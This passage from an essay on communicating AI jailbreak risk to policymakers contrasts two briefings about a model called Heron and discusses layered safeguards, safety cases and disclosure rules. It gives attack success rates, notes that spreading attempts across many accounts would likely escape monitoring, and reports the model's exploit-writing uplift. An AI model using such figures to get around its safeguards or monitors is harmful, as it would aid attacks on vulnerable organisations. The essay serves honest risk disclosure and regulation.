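Only the first sentence is wrong, because the test of the whole system showed that about 2 percent of attacks get through, not 0.1 percent. The others are true or at least defensible, but the minister could easily misunderstand them. She may think Heron faces 100,000 attacks a day. She won't learn that the testers got about 400 usable answers, since none of those came from a universal jailbreak. Experiments with words like "low" and "serious" suggest that they could mean almost anything to her. If a newspaper reports a jailbreak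 next month, she will remember that Larkfield called the risk low and will have no plan.

The second briefing uses the same facts:

> People can get Heron to write code that breaks into computers through known software flaws. In our tests, about one attempt in 500 succeeded. We close an account after 50 blocked requests, so an attacker has roughly a 10 percent chance of success with one account and an 86 percent chance with 20. A skilled attacker would do better, but we don't know by how much. The most likely victims are organisations that are slow to install updates, such as small hospitals and local councils. With its safeguards bypassed, Heron wrote working code for 12 of 40 known flaws, while the best free model did so for 4. We review every closed account within a day, but we would probably miss someone who used hundreds of accounts, and might first hear of them from a victim. In three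 weeks we will have a stricter classifier, which will block about 500,000 harmless requests a day, up from 100,000. We ask you to decide by Friday whether we may release Heron to everyone now or must, until your testers have tried the new classifier, release it only to businesses whose identity we have checked. We would earn more from a full release. Your testers can repeat our tests in a week. If someone publishes a technique that works every time, these numbers will no longer hold and we will ask you to decide again.

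This briefing takes longer to read, but the minister now knows what can happen, who would suffer and how much Heron adds to what an attacker already has. She also knows how Larkfield would notice an attack, what it is doing about the risk and what she has to decide. The company admits its commercial interest and offers a way to check its numbers, which should help with an official who has good reason to doubt what it says. It could add a severity rating, but the minister would still need the comparison with the free model to understand the rating.

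The second briefing can mislead too. A hurried reader might repeat that "Heron fails 86 percent of the time", but that figure is for a determined attacker with 20 accounts. The comparison with the free model is based on only 40 flaws, so Heron's true advantage could be well below three to one. If the minister's staff have to cut the briefing to two sentences, they should keep that comparison, including the number of flaws, and the choice between the two kinds of release.

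ARI's explainer for policymakers is better than either briefing at explaining why safeguards fail. It also gives legislators the sensible aim of making attacks difficult, expensive and risky rather than impossible. ARI points out that a burglar can easily break one window but faces alarms, cameras and the police if he keeps doing it. A minister who had read this would see that making an attacker open 20 accounts helps even though it does not stop him.

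The explainer is weaker on numbers. ARI says its figure of 0.001 percent for five layers assumes the layers are independent, but doesn't explain what happens if that assumption is wrong. The figure also doesn't suit most of the six safeguards ARI lists, because only screening requests and screening answers can block an attack in progress. The others, such as bounties for researchers and reviews after the fact, help the developer find and fix weaknesses, so their success rates can't be multiplied with a filter's. ARI also doesn't mention the harmless requests that filters block, although legislators will hear about them from voters.

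ARI ends with eight possible policies, from independent audits to tax credits, and does not rank them. An unranked list suits legislators who have months to write a bill, but it would be little use to a minister who has to decide by Friday.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares layered safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together greatly reduce infections although none of them works perfectly. The comparison is easy to understand and makes imperfect protection seem normal. But it leaves out the attacker's intelligence, so a briefer who uses it should add that jailbreakers, unlike viruses, study safeguards to find weaknesses.

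### Two objections

Larkfield's lawyers would probably prefer the first briefing. They could argue that a minister who reads "86 percent" may ban Heron, while a rival that admits nothing releases a more dangerous model the same week. The Fable 5 case partly supports this argument, because an administration official held Anthropic's warning about jailbreaks against the company.

But Anthropic's warning was a general one. Larkfield describes a particular danger and offers the minister an option between full release and a ban.

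Vagueness would not protect Larkfield for long either. Amazon, not Anthropic, told the Treasury Secretary about the Fable 5 bypass, and Larkfield's competitors could tell the minister about Heron in the same way. If she first hears about the 400 usable answers from one of them, she will reasonably wonder what else Larkfield left out. If she bans Heron after reading an accurate account, she may be right, and the lawyers would then be arguing for keeping her ignorant so that she makes the decision Larkfield wants.

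The lawyers have a point about the silent rival. A government that punishes only the companies that admit their weaknesses teaches the others to say nothing, so it should require the same admissions from all of them. The California bill would have required a senior officer of each company to sign a yearly statement that included the risk that the company's safety plan was not enough. The European code asks every signatory for a similar account, and the AI Office must respect the confidentiality of what it receives. If every developer had to report a figure like one in 500, Larkfield's would look less like a confession, and the minister could compare it with the others. But the code is voluntary, so a company with something to hide can decline to sign and show compliance in another way.

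Critics of the industry have the opposite worry, that "nothing is perfectly safe" gives companies an excuse for weak safeguards. It can, because the statement is as true of a model that resists experts for weeks as of one that a teenager can jailbreak in a morning. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it was "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, which a company that had done nothing could also have written. Such a company could not have written, as Anthropic did, that it had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch.

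Some experts' remarks are easy to misuse in the same way. ARI quotes Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini as saying of attacks on AI that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere." He was describing how stubborn the problem is, but a developer could quote him to excuse its own weak effort.

The minister can answer the excuse by asking for a number and what it would take to improve it. If Larkfield reduced the success rate from one attempt in 500 to one in 5,000, an attacker with 20 accounts would have an 18 percent chance of success instead of 86. He would need about 200 accounts to get back to 86 percent, which would give the company more opportunities to notice him. Heron still wouldn't be perfectly safe, but a hospital that is late with its updates would be much better off.

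She can also require the company to submit a "safety case", as regulators already do with makers of aircraft and medical devices. The *International AI Safety Report* describes how the developer has to show, with evidence, that its product stays below a limit the regulator has set. The report suggests that outside experts could write an opposing "risk case" for the regulator to read alongside it. For Larkfield, these experts might begin by opening a few hundred accounts.
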